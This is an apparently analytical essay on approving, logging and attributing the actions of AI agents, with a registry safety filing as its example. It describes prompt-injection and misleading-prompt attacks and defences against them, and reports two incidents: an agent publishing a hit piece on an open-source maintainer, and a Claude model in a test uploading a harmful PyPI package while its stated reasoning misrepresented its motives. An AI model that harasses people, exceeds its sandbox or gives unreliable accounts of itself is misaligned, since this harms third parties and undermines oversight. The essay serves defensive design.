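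The registry should send a second notice when the waiting period begins, preferably to another person at the firm, because someone who misread the summary once may misread it again. Withdrawing a declaration should also require the director's approval. Otherwise, an agent that followed injected text could cancel a correct declaration just before the deadline.

A one-day wait would hold up a firm that needs a valid declaration today to get insurance, so the registry might let the director waive the waiting period. How long a purchase can wait depends on what is being sold. A shop can usually hold an order until it packs the goods, but a seller of concert tickets can't keep a seat free for a day in case the buyer changes their mind.

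### Does the prompt match the action?

Browsers and agents that ask for confirmation often base the prompt on a button's label or the model's own summary. Someone who controls the page can influence both. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a page where a button labelled "Save draft" transfers 5,000 to a stranger. The user sees an ordinary prompt about saving the draft and says yes, which approves the transfer. Security researchers call this kind of attack "Lies-in-the-Loop".

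The Action Card is a prompt that the browser builds from the form an agent is about to submit. The browser's code reads the form's destination, the recipient, the amount of money and any file the agent is uploading. It shows these details outside the web page, where the page can't alter them, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button. It warns the user if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. When the form is sent, the browser blocks the request if the recipient or amount differs from what the user approved.

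Irshad and colleagues built this into a browser and tested it on 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 without. They used local test pages and counted an attack as successful only if the server received the harmful submission. The main results cover 293 trials with five models.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0 |
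| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Action Card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The ordinary prompt interrupted every legitimate task and stopped hardly any attacks. In the last row, telling the model which text to distrust made no difference to the attacks that got through, which suggests that the protection came from the card. The browser's final comparison also blocked an attack in which the page replaced the recipient after approval, but Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests of changing pages to future work. Three of the five models ran only a subset of the scenarios, once each.

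In these trials, the researchers used a program instead of a person to approve actions. The program trusted a harmless label on an ordinary prompt and rejected every action that the Action Card marked as risky. The 0% therefore shows that the browser either marked each attempted attack as risky or stopped it at the final comparison. It doesn't show that people would read the warnings, which Irshad and colleagues plan to study with human participants.

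The card would also do little to catch an error in the example filing. Its warnings cover recipients, amounts and unrequested submissions, but a safety declaration has no recipient or amount, and the director did ask the agent to file it. The filing would probably count as routine and need only a single tap, and the card's list of details has no place for the answer about open faults. A browser can't identify the most important field on every site, but the registry can identify it on its own form.

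### Signed approval for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties approval to exact content in a way that the seller can check. Suppose the firm's agent orders the replacement guard from a parts supplier. With the director present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies roughly these steps:

1. The supplier sends the agent a signed description of the order, including the price.
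2. The agent prepares two mandates, which are signed permissions. One covers the order and the other the payment, and both contain a digest of the supplier's description.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the order to the director and obtains the director's signature on the mandates. This screen has to run on ordinary code, without a language model.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the director's card details, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
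5. The agent sends that credential and the order mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the digest with its own description before completing the sale.

If the price rises between the third and fifth steps, the director's approval no longer fits the order.

AP2 also has a mode for when the user is away. The director approves an open mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price. The open mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent couldn't use a copy of it. Once the agent finds an order within the limits, it signs the final mandates with its key, and the supplier checks the order against every limit. Google gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, when waiting for a person's approval could mean missing them.

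A lost reply is more dangerous in this mode, because the agent might buy the guard from a second supplier under the same open mandate. AP2 therefore forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it receives a signed rejection of the first attempt. If no reply arrives, the firm may have to wait for its part, but it won't pay twice. However, AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that depends on the agent's compliance is fairly weak protection. The company that holds the card details receives the payment mandates for both orders and is probably in the best position to refuse the second.

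The supplier also has to trust whoever signed. AP2 accepts either the user's own credential or a signature from an agent provider on a trust list, and one company may fill several roles. A provider could therefore run both the agent and the trusted surface, and also sign for the user. The supplier would then rely on that provider to have shown the order to the director.

A digest hides its contents only if nobody can guess them. AP2 therefore requires the supplier's signature to include some randomness, which stops people from working out an order by calculating the digests of likely ones. The registry's declaration is much easier to guess than an order. Someone who saw the digest of an unpublished draft and knew the firm, year and director would only have to try the four combinations of the two true-or-false answers. Adding a random value to each draft before calculating the digest prevents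 this.

Otherwise, the registry doesn't need AP2's mandates. AP2 notes that when the user sees and approves the finished order, an ordinary checkout can often replace the mandates. The registry's app is similar because the registry runs both the approval screen and the server.

Google released version 0.2 of AP2, the current specification, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards. On 28 April 2026, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on standards for agents' purchases that draws on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. UCP, the commerce protocol that many online stores already announce, has an extension for AP2 mandates, but it applies only when both the store and the agent's platform support it, so a store that required a mandate for every agent's order would have to turn some agents away.

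### When the agent answers for the user

Sites already ask for many confirmations that an agent can answer by itself. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied how the layout of such choices affects agents when nobody is attacking them. In one task, an agent needs a particular photo and can grant access to only that photo or to more. In another, it has to enter a payment password for one order only.

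The researchers built seven such tasks, each in ten layouts under eleven conditions, and tested agents running on three models. An answer counted as correct only if the agent chose the narrowest permission that still allowed the task. The table covers the five tasks that involve a single permission. The last three columns are for pages that highlighted the broad option and preselected it.

| Model | Correct, neutral page | Correct, broad option favoured | Same page, with a reminder to grant the minimum | Same page, with a second checker |
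|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82% | 26% | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72% | 12% | 22% | 100% |
| GPT6-Luna | 88% | 40% | 56% | 100% |

On the pages that favoured the broad option, the agents without a defence still completed 98–100% of their tasks. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the extra access.

The second checker is a separate call to the same model. It reads the options as text and never receives the screenshot, so highlighting can't influence it directly. If it disagrees with the agent, both review the options again. This worked very well on tasks with one permission but was much less reliable on tasks with two. On the two-permission tasks with the same page design, Qwen3.5-9B with the checker never finished a task with both permissions right, while GPT6-Luna always did. A more capable model may therefore help more than an elaborate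 check.

Wang and colleagues also tested pages that added two confirmation dialogs after the agent chose the correct permission. Compared with the neutral page, the task completion rate fell by 24 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 12 for Qwen3.5-9B and 4 for GPT6-Luna. If the registry adds dialogs that the agent can answer, it may lose some honest filings without involving the director. The registry also shouldn't preselect "no open faults", since agents tend to accept preselected options.

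### Which steps need a question?

An agent's software could ask the user only about steps that involve content from outside the site. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) proposes INTACT, a system that does this by judging each part of a page by its function and origin. A browser can distinguish a link, which can open a page, from a plain heading, which can't do anything, whatever its text says. INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element.

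INTACT shows the model one page element at a time, without the text of any other element, and the model decides whether the task requires a click, some typing or a selection there. If a note elsewhere on the page says to press "Buy", that note isn't in the model's input when it evaluates the "Buy" button. Ordinary code in INTACT then checks that the element allows the chosen action, and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party.

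Iqbal inserted one attack into a copy of each of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to obey injected instructions. An ordinary planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a planned step, but none of those could have done more than trigger a question to the user. Iqbal measured the agents' plans and didn't carry them out on the live sites.

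When the pages contained no attack, INTACT would not have asked the user anything on 979 of the 1,091. Of the other 112 tasks, 58 involved a consent dialog run by another company, such as a cookie notice. The added security raised the median planning time from 2.5 to 83 seconds per task, though Iqbal estimates that running more of the model's calls in parallel would reduce it to about 12. On 3.7% of tasks, an AI judge considered the ordinary planner's choice of elements suitable but not INTACT's.

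This rule suits the parts supplier's page, which may contain advertisements and other companies' widgets. It wouldn't pause the example filing, because the filing button belongs to the registry's own site. Iqbal also excludes attacks that span several pages, such as a contractor's email that affects what the agent later enters at the registry.

INTACT could ask about every step that sends something out of the browser, but it would then ask many more questions. About 48% of the steps in its plans for ordinary tasks sent something out, or roughly 1.5 per task, although many of the planned steps were unnecessary. The page's code shows that a button sends a request, but not whether the request is a search or a legal declaration. Iqbal leaves that judgement to another layer of software. The site's owner is best placed to make that judgement for a consequential filing.

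### Do people read what they approve?

The best figures on human approval come from programming agents, which ask for permission far more often than a registry would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Those users were not necessarily careless, because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges.

In a more revealing test, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it used the data to justify replacing most manual prompts with automatic review. Still, the drop within a session is good evidence that repeated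 prompts wear people down.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points to the same problem. It covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command that ran a long script. Some reports involved both.

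These findings are evidence against confirming every step, but they also weaken the argument that people will read prompts if they are rare. The testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. Prompts therefore need to be fewer and to ask something the reader can judge. Hyrax reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject many plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. Five answers about the director's own workshop are more like a plan than an obscure command.

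An automatic classifier wouldn't solve the registry's problem either. It can recognise a command that deletes files, but it can't check whether the part for the guard has arrived.

### Does a pause defeat the purpose of an agent?

An agent that keeps asking for approval saves its user little work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who respond to repeated prompts by turning them all off. Those users are less protected than they would be with a few well-chosen prompts.

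The usual answer is to pause only for consequential actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and suggests a stronger warning or an extra confirmation when it can't. In Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls, about 0.8% were irreversible, so prompting only for those would interrupt the user about once every 125 calls. Some users already work this way. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer lets Claude Code write all of his code without individual approvals, but reviews what it does when the work affects other teams.

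I find this answer convincing for the registry. The agent still finds the guidance, reads the inspection reports and prepares the draft, while the director spends perhaps a minute a year approving it.

Asking the user to confirm each consequential action works less well when the agent takes such actions every day. If an agent pays forty suppliers a day, a prompt for each payment brings back prompt fatigue, and with a single approval for all forty, the user may only skim the list. For routine payments, it is probably better to have the user set limits in advance, as in AP2's open mandates, and to prompt only when an amount is unusually large or a supplier is new. But these limits would not stop an agent from repeatedly ordering the wrong part if each order stayed within them.

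## How can it be shown later what an agent did and for whom?

Suppose the director approves the declaration without noticing the answer about open faults, and six months later the worn guard injures a worker. The firm's insurer asks who declared that every repair was finished. The director blames the agent, and the agent provider says the director approved the filing. Whether anyone can settle this depends on what the registry and the provider recorded at the time.

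### What the registry should keep

| Item | What to store | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The five values, and the summary as the director's app displayed it | Whether the director saw the words "Every repair is finished" |
| Time | When the draft arrived, when the director approved it and when the entry became public, by the registry's clock | Whether the filing came before or after the repair |
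| Software | The web address behind the verified signature, or a note that there was no signature | Which provider's agent sent the draft |
| User | The firm's number and the account that gave the agent access | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Permission | The token's scope, issue date and expiry date | Whether the agent stayed within what the director allowed |
| Approval | The app's signature over the draft number and digest, or a note that nobody approved | Whether someone confirmed these exact answers |

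The registry should store the signed parts of the request and the public key it used to check them. Agent providers eventually remove old keys from their directories, and without a copy the registry couldn't repeat the check a year later. The registry shouldn't store the token, because anyone who could read the log could use the token.

The registry can't record which inspection report the agent read or why it decided that the guard was not an open fault, because both steps happened in the agent provider's software. The provider or the firm has to keep the director's instruction, the documents the agent opened and the model version. If both sides also store the receipt number, an investigator can match their records.

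### When the log shows only a person

If the agent works in the director's browser with the director's ordinary login, the registry's log may contain a single line. With a separate credential for the agent and approval by phone, it contains two:

```
Ordinary login
  09:14:06  account=director  filed declaration  receipt=90215

Separate credential
  09:02:51  agent=agent.example  for=[the firm]  saved draft 4417
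  09:14:06  account=director  device=phone  approved draft 4417  receipt=90215
```

The single line suggests that the director typed the answers. If the agent gave a wrong answer, the registry's record gives the director no evidence of it. A director who typed a false answer could also blame an agent for it.

The registry also loses the ability to find related mistakes. Suppose one version of the agent treats every fault with a part on order as closed. If the log included the agent's identity, the registry could list all the declarations the provider's agent prepared that month and ask those firms to check them, rather than having to ask every firm, as it would with ordinary logins.

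A site that can't detect agents in ordinary browsers can at least ask on the form whether software prepared the answers. People can lie, but most firms have no reason to.

### How a transparency log works

A log in an ordinary database is only as reliable as the people who can edit it. An administrator at the registry could change the answer about open faults, along with the log line that recorded it. A transparency log makes such changes detectable. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe one for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and the same method works for declarations:

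1. The log's operator computes a digest, or hash, of each entry.
2. The operator joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash remains. This is the root. Changing any entry changes the root.
3. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.
4. The firm gets a receipt, which contains the position of its entry, the signature on the root and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root.
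5. An insurer with a copy of the declaration and the receipt hashes the declaration, combines the result with the hashes in the receipt one by one, and checks the signature against the root this produces.

In a seven-entry example from Laurie and colleagues, the proof for the fourth entry consists of three hashes: the hash of the third entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last three.

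Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. Twenty hashes are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, so a proof for one declaration among a million needs at most 20. At 32 bytes each, they take 640 bytes, plus the signature and some labels. A list of the hashes of all one million entries would take 32 megabytes.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. For a million entries, it needs at most 21 hashes.

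A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to insurers and the other to the firm. Each version would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues therefore write that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Insurers can reduce how much they need to trust it by comparing the roots they receive or by relying on witnesses. Witnesses are independent organisations that check each new root against the last one they saw and sign it too.

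The general standard for logs of this kind is RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard. In it, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) compare registering a statement to having it notarised. Under this architecture, known as SCITT, the log's operator checks the issuer's signature, applies a published policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone who has the operator's public key can check the receipt offline. A companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, defines the receipt's format.

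### Proposals for logging agents

At least three internet drafts from 2026 apply these ideas to agents. All three are individual proposals, which anyone can submit and which have no formal standing at the IETF. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) is the SCITT working group's own draft, but the interface it describes for submitting statements isn't specific to agents.

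| Draft | What goes into the log | Who vouches for an entry | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* | Each consequential action | The organisation running the agent, while an independent party keeps the log | 15 October 2026 |
| *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* | The creation, suspension and retirement of an agent's identity | The platform that issued the identity and also runs the log | 27 November 2026 |
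| *The Agent Record* | An agent's keys and history, and hashes of its memory and of claims about other agents | Whoever holds the agent's key or its login at the log | 13 February 2027 |

The drafts don't cite the SCITT standard consistently. *The Agent Record* gives the wrong number for it, RFC 9902, and the *AI Agent Execution Profile* cites an earlier draft of it.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) comes closest to what the example filing needs. Each record must identify the agent, its version and the organisation running it, and include the time of the action and hashes of what the agent received and produced. However, the fields for the user, the scopes the agent held and evidence of the user's intent are optional, so a record could meet the draft's minimum without showing for whom the agent acted. The registry should require those fields.

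Emirdag links each agent's records in a chain, with each record including a hash of the one before, and writes that this gives the same guarantee as a proof from a tree. The chain does fix the order of the records, but checking an old record against the newest one requires recomputing every link in between. With a million later records, that takes about 40 megabytes of data, compared with 640 bytes for a tree. This difference might matter for a busy purchasing agent, but not for a firm's agent that files once a year.

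The log described in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) records what happens to an agent's identity but not what the agent does. The registry could use such a log to find out whether the platform had suspended an agent before the agent filed. Hood stresses that agents can't forge their own history, because only the platform can add entries. However, the platform could still leave out its own mistakes. Software for checking logs of this type already exists, such as *ans-verify*, a code library that checks receipts for agent registrations.

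The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) describes a working log that serves a community of more than 600 agents and publishes a new signed root every five minutes. No outside developer has yet rebuilt the log's checking software from the specification alone, but two reviewers examined the existing software. Within a day, each found a case in which it checked a signature using a key that came with the record. A forger could have passed that check by making up a record, signing it with a new key and supplying both. An insurer should therefore get the registry's public key directly from the registry, never from the receipt it wants to check.

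### What a log can't show

A perfect receipt for the declaration would prove that the firm's entry has been in the log, unchanged, since a certain time, but not that the equipment had no open faults. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and that issuers can make false statements by accident or on purpose.

It also doesn't prove that the director wanted the filing. If the logged entry includes the signature from the director's app, an investigator can tell that someone with the director's phone approved those exact answers, but no log can record whether the director read them.

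The hardest thing to show is that the log is complete. Emirdag numbers each agent's records so that a gap reveals a deleted one. But if the agent's software never records an action, the next recorded action takes the next number and leaves no gap. Emirdag also acknowledges that an organisation and its log keeper could together invent or remove records, and anyone who relies only on that log would not notice.

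Other people can close much of this gap for filings. If insurers accept only declarations that come with a receipt, a firm gains nothing by keeping its declaration out of the log. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to put the same pressure on companies that issue certificates. The registry and the agent provider can also compare their records, since a filing that appears in only one needs an explanation.

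This pressure works because the firm wants something from the insurer. It doesn't work on someone whose agent publishes an attack on a stranger, because that person doesn't need anyone to accept a receipt.

### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, judged that the code was AI-generated and closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written criticising Shambaugh, and that it appeared to run on OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents. The post accused him of "gatekeeping". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier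 contributions for signs of hypocrisy.

Anyone could read the post and see which account had linked to it, but nobody could tell who was responsible for the agent. The agent stayed active on GitHub while Shambaugh looked for its owner. In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously and apologised. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied commissioning the post or reading it before it appeared.

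That denial is now almost impossible to check. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the agent had switched between models from several companies, so no company had a complete record of its work, and the operator deleted the machine it ran on. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, says the agent acted autonomously. 404 Media is more cautious about such claims because people often posed as agents on Moltbook. The surviving evidence is consistent with either the agent writing the post by itself or the operator asking for it.

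A transparency log of hashes would not have helped much here. A hash can confirm that a copy of the operator's instructions is genuine, but it can't recover the text once every copy is gone. It would have helped more if GitHub or the blog's host had known who owned the agent, and if the model companies had kept their parts of the record long enough for somebody to ask for them.

### The package uploaded during a test

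In the second case, by contrast, there were ample records, but nobody had examined them. During a cybersecurity test, a Claude model published a harmful package on PyPI, a public site from which Python programmers install software. The test's instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

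The model had opened the PyPI account itself, so the account details probably wouldn't have led anyone to Anthropic. Anthropic found the incident in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review its transcripts of 141,006 test runs. It also found two other break-ins and set out to notify the three organisations affected. It had reached two of them by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

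This search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. Reading a record seven months later can still help explain an incident, but by then it is too late to limit the damage.

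The transcripts also included the model's written reasoning, which turned out to be poor evidence of why it acted. In July, Anthropic took the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as evidence that it believed this. By September, the company thought the model's reasoning was biased, since the model had discounted strong signs that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that they were real, the model usually continued. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account.

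Emirdag's record has an optional field for a hash of an agent's reasoning. In the dispute about the guard, that reasoning could show which report the agent opened and what it wrote about the fault. But it should not be treated as decisive, especially if it contains a convenient explanation.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Shambaugh had to wait for an anonymous operator to volunteer an explanation. In both cases, finding out what had happened depended on the goodwill of the party that held the records, which is the best argument for having someone else keep a copy.

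### Correcting and withdrawing an entry

Since nobody can edit a transparency log without being detected, the registry has to correct a declaration by adding another one. In SCITT, a later statement from the same issuer about the same subject can replace an earlier one. *The Agent Record* also lets other parties add a dispute, which refers to the original entry without changing it and states what would lead them to withdraw the dispute. The registry could allow a safety inspector to add disputes.

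The old receipt remains mathematically valid after a correction. An insurer that saved the receipt for "no open faults" could check it a year later and get the same result. Steele and colleagues recognise that some receipts should be revocable but leave the method to others. They do allow receipts to expire, so the registry could issue receipts that last a month. Insurers should also ask the registry for the latest entry before they set a premium.

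Birkholz and colleagues allow an exception to the rule that a log is append-only. If someone steals the key that a log's operator uses to sign receipts, the operator may roll the log back to a point before the theft. Firms that filed declarations after that point may then have to register them again, so they should keep their own copies.

A simple site can mark an entry as withdrawn instead of deleting it, even if the site doesn't run a log. The Pledge Wall calls its entries permanent, but it could display "withdrawn" and a date next to a company that an agent had signed up by mistake. Readers would learn more from that than if the name were removed without notice.

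### How much should be permanent?

SCITT is meant to prevent people who make authoritative statements from being able to "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". The matplotlib case shows why that is useful. But a permanent public log of that agent's posts would also have preserved the attack on Shambaugh, even if the operator had wanted to take it down. Logging the actions of an agent that runs someone's errands also creates a record of that person's life.

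Storing hashes instead of text reduces the exposure but does not eliminate it. Emirdag's log would still reveal when and how often an agent acts, and the draft says access to this information needs the same protection as the contents. For certain actions, such as payments, the draft requires the organisation to remove sensitive details and store hashes of them. As with the digest of an unpublished declaration, someone could recover a phone number by hashing possible numbers until one matches, and the draft's format has no field for a random value to prevent this.

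Receipts can leak information too. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only notices of data breaches, where each receipt reveals how many breaches were logged before it. The registry should therefore put corrections in the same log as ordinary declarations, so that a receipt doesn't reveal how many corrections came before it.

Emirdag leaves erasure requests to whoever runs the log. The registry can prepare for them by keeping the readable records in an ordinary database and logging only a hash of each record combined with a random value. To erase a record, the registry deletes the text and the random value. The remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, and proofs for the other entries still work.

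The declaration is meant to be public, so publishing it does little harm to the firm's privacy. Insurers need the director's approval, the agent's identity and the details of the token only if there is a dispute. The registry should keep those records in restricted storage for a fixed period, perhaps as long as someone injured by the equipment could still bring a claim. It should then delete them, even though it will no longer be able to say whether the director or the agent answered the question about the guard.

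## Who is legally bound when an agent signs, submits or buys?

Good records can show that the firm's agent placed an order or filed a declaration, but whether the firm is bound is a legal question with a different answer for each. An order for a replacement guard forms a contract, which can bind a buyer who never read it. A safety declaration is a person's statement about facts, and its legal force depends partly on what that person knew.

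### Contracts that nobody read

Since about 2000, American law has had rules for contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Both UETA and the U.S. Code use the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without an individual's review. The term covers AI agents and much older software, such as a program that reorders stock.

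Under Section 14 of UETA, in the version published in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that the agent will then complete the sale.

If the firm's agent orders a guard through a supplier's automatic checkout, neither side can escape the contract just because nobody looked at it. According to the official comment on section 14, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, so a term that would be unenforceable in a paper contract is also unenforceable in one formed by two programs.

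Section 9 addresses whose contract it is, which section 14 leaves open. An electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. Under the official comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. So a supplier that kept a signed approval from the director would have a much stronger case than one with only a session ID in its log.

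The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to interstate and foreign commerce. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so courts have to look to other law, such as section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act.

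Suppose a supplier receives three bad orders in the firm's name:

- **The agent misreads the parts list and orders the wrong guard.** The firm's own tool was doing the firm's task, so the order is almost certainly the firm's.
- **A thief copies the firm's token and orders a guard with other software.** Neither the firm nor its tool acted, so section 9 doesn't make the order the firm's. The firm may still have to pay if it agreed to answer for its credentials or handled them carelessly.
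- **The agent follows injected text and orders ten guards.** The firm's tool placed the order, but a stranger chose it.

Section 9 has no specific rule for the third order. If the supplier planted the text, the firm can rely on the law of fraud. If the supplier is honest, a court could compare the order to a theft, or it could hold the firm responsible for choosing an agent that a web page could redirect. The second view seems more likely to prevail because the firm, unlike the supplier, could have limited what the agent could buy.

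Attribution also matters on SaySigned, where the sender initially holds every signer's token. To enforce an agreement made there, a company still has to prove that the other company's signature was that company's own act.

### A chance to correct mistakes

If a person shopping on the supplier's site types 22 guards instead of 2, Section 10 of UETA lets them cancel the order, provided the site's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the supplier promptly and follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and they can't have benefited from the goods. The supplier's terms can't remove this right.

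A site can avoid such cancellations by showing the buyer the order and asking them to check it. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits for this reason, and cites the rule as one reason many agent platforms still don't act entirely on their own.

The law is less clear when the agent makes the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule as letting individuals avoid transactions that their agents entered without an opportunity for correction. But section 10 covers an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". If the director asked for 2 guards and the firm's own agent ordered 22, section 10 may not apply, because the agent made the error.

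The firm could reasonably reply that if the agent's acts count as the firm's own, the agent's errors should too. But section 10 protects "individuals", which is a further difficulty for a firm. Where section 10 doesn't help, the general law of mistake applies. It mostly helps a buyer when the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or when enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

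The rule also doesn't ensure that a person sees the confirmation. An agent can click through the supplier's review page, and the supplier can then argue that it offered an opportunity to correct the order. Section 10 therefore gives sites a reason to add a review page, but much less reason to check who is using it. The registry's approval by phone would go beyond what UETA encourages.

### The United Nations model law

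The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to states that December. UNCITRAL (2025) contains the text and a guide for legislators. Like UETA, the Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models often do.

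Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions to a person, for example in a contract between them or by accepting a platform's rules. Without such a procedure, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide lists relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited.

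For the machine guard order, most of these factors point to the firm, which deployed the agent, chose the task and receives the part. The agent provider controls much of how the agent works but has no use for the guard. The firm doesn't have to know about the agent's individual steps, and it can't reject the order solely because the outcome was unexpected.

The guide separates attribution, which identifies the person behind an output, from liability, which is what that person owes under other law. The Model Law does not settle any claim the firm may have against its agent provider.

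Article 8, which states can choose to leave out, gives users a limited defence. The supplier can't rely on an order if two conditions are met:

1. The firm could not reasonably have expected the order.
2. The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm didn't expect it.

An order for 22 guards might meet the first condition but not the second, because the supplier may not know how many machines the firm has. An order for 22,000 from a small workshop would probably meet both. The guide applies article 8 to third-party interference as well as programming and transmission errors, so it could cover prompt injection. But a supplier with no reason to notice anything wrong could still hold the buyer to the sale.

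| Question | UETA | UNCITRAL Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| Can software form a contract that nobody reviewed? | Yes (section 14) | Yes (article 5) |
| Whose act is it? | The person's, if the other side can prove it (section 9) | Set by an agreed procedure, otherwise the person using the system for that purpose (article 7) |
| What if a person makes a slip on an automated site? | The person may cancel if the site offered no chance to correct it (section 10) | Not covered |
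| What if the software does something its user didn't expect? | No specific rule, so the general law of mistake applies | The act is still the user's, but the other side may be unable to rely on it (optional article 8) |

Article 8 covers a machine that acts in ways its user didn't expect. This problem is more typical of AI agents than the one UETA's special rule covers, which is a person making a mistake while dealing with a machine. A state with only UETA therefore lacks a rule made for unexpected actions by an agent.

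Article 8 would be hard to apply if the supplier's checkout were also automatic, since no employee would have known about the order when it arrived. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring what a party knows or intends from how it designed and deployed its system, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

### Software as its user's tool

Singapore's Court of Appeal had already faced that problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by computer. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine caused the exchange's software to stop receiving outside prices. With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program used a fallback price its programmer had set, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software automatically bought at that price on behalf of other customers.

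Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would intentionally pay so much. The programs were deterministic, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not expected other traders to buy at that price by mistake, and B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have undone the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have recognised a fundamental error.

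The majority's method doesn't work well for a language model. B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price, but nobody chose in advance how the firm's agent would classify a guard with a part on order. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for software that could be said to have a mind of its own. Mance's approach would be easier to use with AI agents, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have thought of a transaction without reconstructing how the software arrived at it.

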